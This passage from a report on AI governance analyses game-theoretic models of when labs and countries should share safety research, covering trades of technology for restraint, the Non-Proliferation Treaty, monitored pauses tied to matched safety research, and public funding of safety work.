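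Delaying publication can keep a result from a rival for less time than the full delay, because the rival may find it independently. If the rival has a 10% chance of doing so each month, a six-month delay keeps the result from it for an average of 4.7 months. The same delay would keep a safety method from the rival for just as long, so a lab should delay only results that also reveal a lot about capabilities.

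Blomquist and colleagues roughly sort safety work by how easily developers can separate it from capability research. They think developers can separate monitoring tools, testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, but that work on alignment, reliability and the supervision of very advanced systems is much harder to separate. For sensitive details, they suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. An intermediary could, for example, run one lab's test on another lab's model and report only the result.

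Restricted sharing can be safer than both full publication and publish-and-secure when there is a careless outside developer. In the earlier two-lab example, a careless third developer that could read the labs' published work cut the chance of avoiding disaster from 56% to 22.5%. If the labs shared only with each other and the third developer never finished a system, the chance would stay at 56%, compared with 25% under publish-and-secure.

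But restricted sharing reduces outside scrutiny. Suppose a new monitoring method has a hidden flaw, and each of five approved teams has a 20% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If the lab also published the method, and 50 outsiders each had a 3% chance, the overall chance of spotting the flaw would rise to 93%. Openness also lets the public see what labs are working on, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider necessary for holding them to account. Bostrom similarly favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

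### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could share some capability research and ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a leading and a following country that can make such a deal. In each period, each country chooses whether to do research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Each discovery has a small chance of being a decisive breakthrough, called transformative AI in the model.

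Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, while the follower gains useful technology without paying for research. The deal also reduces accidents, because only one country is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

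In their main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a country that has it alone, and 0.45 to each country if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser pays 4. The deal works if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead:

- At a gap of one, the follower refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader refuses, because the follower is unlikely to catch up.

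At the model's discount rate, sharing one discovery lowers the leader's total payoff by about 8.6 compared with keeping it exclusive. Losing the race instead of winning it lowers the payoff by 95. The leader is willing to keep sharing only while the follower has a realistic chance of winning. If the loser's penalty is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between them, so higher stakes can make a deal possible.

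This pattern appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep racing, but not so valuable that no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and follower. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

### Why cash can fail

A leader couldn't simply pay the follower to stay out of the race. The leader's gap would widen with every discovery, until the follower could no longer threaten to return and the leader had no reason to pay. A follower that expected the payments to stop would start racing before that point. A leader that expected this would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning would apply at each earlier point, so the deal would fail from the start. One large payment wouldn't work either, since the follower could take the money and continue its research.

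Shared technology keeps the follower strong enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise. This advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are slow, cash can also work, and Stafford and Trager find cases where only cash works. Cash leaves the follower less able than shared technology would to resume racing if relations collapse.

The deal can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the follower can do research in secret, but an accident would expose that research. For some parameter values, the cost and the danger of exposure are enough to keep the follower from cheating. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader goes too long without a discovery and runs out of things to share.

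The model leaves out spending on safety, and it requires the follower to accept that its rival will reach the decisive technology first. A small country might agree to that to get useful AI and protection, but a great power probably would not.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected that they would give up the bomb and get nothing in return. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade.

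The superpowers revised the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. In exchange, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency also advises them on preventing reactor accidents and protecting nuclear fuel from theft, so the bargain spreads safety knowledge too.

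About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from sharing civilian nuclear technology. The political scientist Dane Swango argues that the United States did not commit to helping members when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Many countries that did not build weapons were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

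The treaty supports the model's claim about the gap. The superpowers made concessions partly because some countries were close to building a bomb, and most of the others were too far from one to prefer a race. The treaty offers less guidance for rivals of similar strength. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated limits on both arsenals, rather than asking each other to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for reactors.

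### Making safety research part of a pause

Gan models an agreement in which two rival countries stop capability research and let monitors check that they have. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both race. Pausing lowers each country's payoff by 0.2 and racing lowers it by 0.8. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. These invented numbers give the following payoffs.

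| Outcome | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing, whatever the other did, so both would race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of the 3.2 from undetected cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because its expected payoff is then no higher than the payoff of about 2.5 from mutual restraint (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

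The longer a pause lasts, the less time monitors have to discover cheating. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a follower that cheats after 24 months needs only 5.7 months. Monitors must then work harder to have the same 32% chance of discovering the cheating in time. At the start, enough monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each gains by pausing instead of racing. The loss overtakes the gain at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, and reaches 1.8 at month 24.

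Gan then adds a term that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, which monitors would also verify. This extends the agreement in three steps:

1. **The pause becomes safer.** In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the term cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by 32%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which gives 6.8%.
2. **Cheating becomes less attractive.** The payoff from pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the payoffs from cheating and racing stay the same. A 27% chance of discovery is now enough to deter cheating.
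3. **Monitoring becomes more worthwhile.** Each country gains 1.6 from the pause instead of 1.5 and will pay up to that amount.

The agreement now remains workable with a catch-up time as short as 5.4 months, so it lasts until month 25.5. The extension remains if inspecting the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, keeping the agreement workable until month 31.8.

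The term works because a country that cheats loses its benefit. Research that anyone could read would also make cheating and racing safer. Gan does not examine this case, but the problem follows from the same payoffs. If published research cut the risks of pausing, racing and cheating by 32% each, pausing would be worth 2.6, racing 1.4 and cheating 3.5. Each country would then gain only 1.2 by pausing instead of racing, and it would take a 43% chance of discovery to deter cheating. The agreement would require a catch-up time of 12.6 months, which is longer than the follower needs even at the start, so there would be no pause. The countries would race with a 27% risk instead of pausing with a 6.8% risk. If published research cut each risk by 10%, a pause would be possible, but only until about month 13.

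Publishing would still be better if an agreement was unlikely, because it would reduce the risk of a race from 40% to 27%.

Several of Gan's assumptions favour an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The safety term would not be enough to make a pause workable, but halving the cost of monitoring would. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so two countries that expect each other to race will both race.

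The result also changes when Gan uses the simulated risks, 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race, instead of the milder ones. A country would then rather let its rival cheat than return to a race that dangerous, so its threat to restart the race is not believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

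### Paying for research that everyone can use

Publishing safety research does not solve free-riding. In the model of two equal labs, full sharing reduced each lab's safety spending from half to a third of its resources. Governments could require labs to spend more on safety, or pay for safety research themselves.

Suppose capability research stays secret and the two labs are fully hostile. If a rule fixed each lab's safety spending at one half, effective safety would rise from 0.67 to 1, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 33% to 50%. Each lab's payoff would also rise, from 17% to 25%.

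If a public laboratory instead did 0.3 units of safety research and gave it to both labs, each would cut its own safety spending from 0.33 to 0.23. Effective safety would rise by only 0.1, because the labs would use the other two thirds of the help to go faster. To match the spending rule, the public laboratory would have to do a full unit of research, which equals one lab's entire resources. With the rule in place, the 0.3 units would add their full value and raise the winner's chance of avoiding disaster to 65%.

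The spending rule depends on knowing what counts as safety research, and labs could meet it by relabelling capability work. Public funding avoids this problem if the public laboratory chooses its own projects.

Blomquist and colleagues, who examine AI safety as a global public good without recommending a particular policy, describe three ways in which such goods depend on contributions. Each suggests a different use of public money:

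- If one breakthrough would protect everyone, a government could concentrate its money on the most promising project.
- If the least careful developer determines the danger, it could help that developer adopt basic safeguards.
- If safety depends on everybody's combined effort, it could seek contributions from many countries.

A single government may have enough at stake to fund safety research alone. If a disaster would cost it 1,000 and research costing 5 would cut the risk by one percentage point, the research would save it 10 on average, so it should fund the research even if no other country contributes.

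Calling safety a public good also has drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues warn that it may blur the responsibility of the few companies and governments that create most of the danger. Companies may also invest less if they must give away research they paid for. Poorer countries may worry that shared safety requirements will slow their access to AI, as some feared that emissions limits would slow their industrial growth.

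### What governments and labs proposed in 2026

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in 2026, combines openness with an enforceable limit on AI development. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would make their research transparent.

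The planned pause would last five years, more than twice the 25.5 months that Gan's example allows with matched safety research. Gan's dates are not forecasts, and the pause in the example starts at a lower capability level. But the comparison suggests that Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, a quicker response to cheating, or larger gains from cooperation.

Companies have made only limited commitments. The Paris call, the White House accord and the planned standards body could spread warnings and test results, but accounts of them mention no duty to share safety methods, no minimum spending on safety and no limit on the speed of AI development.

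### Which policy fits which conditions

The table shows the best policy under each condition, according to the models. Real races usually meet several of these conditions at once, and they can call for different policies. In such cases, the threat from third parties probably deserves the most weight, because a lab can delay publishing but cannot undo it.

| Condition | Policy the models favour | What the result depends on |
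|---|---|---|
| Racers are equal | Share safety research and some capability research with each other, by agreement | No careless outsider can use the research |
| One racer is clearly ahead | Publish safety research and guard capabilities | The follower relies on copying, and the leader spends its lead on safety |
| A follower is close enough to threaten the leader | Trade some technology for restraint | The follower accepts second place, and the gap is neither too small nor too large |
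| Enmity is low | Share safety research, with a limit on speed | Labs keep funding safety, but a safer technology may tempt them to take more risk |
| Enmity is high | Share safety research, with required spending | Racers already take the greatest risks they can, but they free-ride more |
| Safety and capability research overlap little | Publish safety research widely | Rivals adopt what they read |
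| Safety and capability research overlap a lot | Share with vetted parties or after a delay, and publish only if the nearest rival is reckless | Someone can judge the overlap before publication |
| Third parties could misuse the research or join the race | Guard capabilities, and restrict safety work that helps attackers | Attackers could not find the research themselves, and fixes are slow or costly |
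| Rivals can verify a pause | Make matched safety research a condition of the pause | Monitoring costs less than each side gains, and cheaters lose access to the research |
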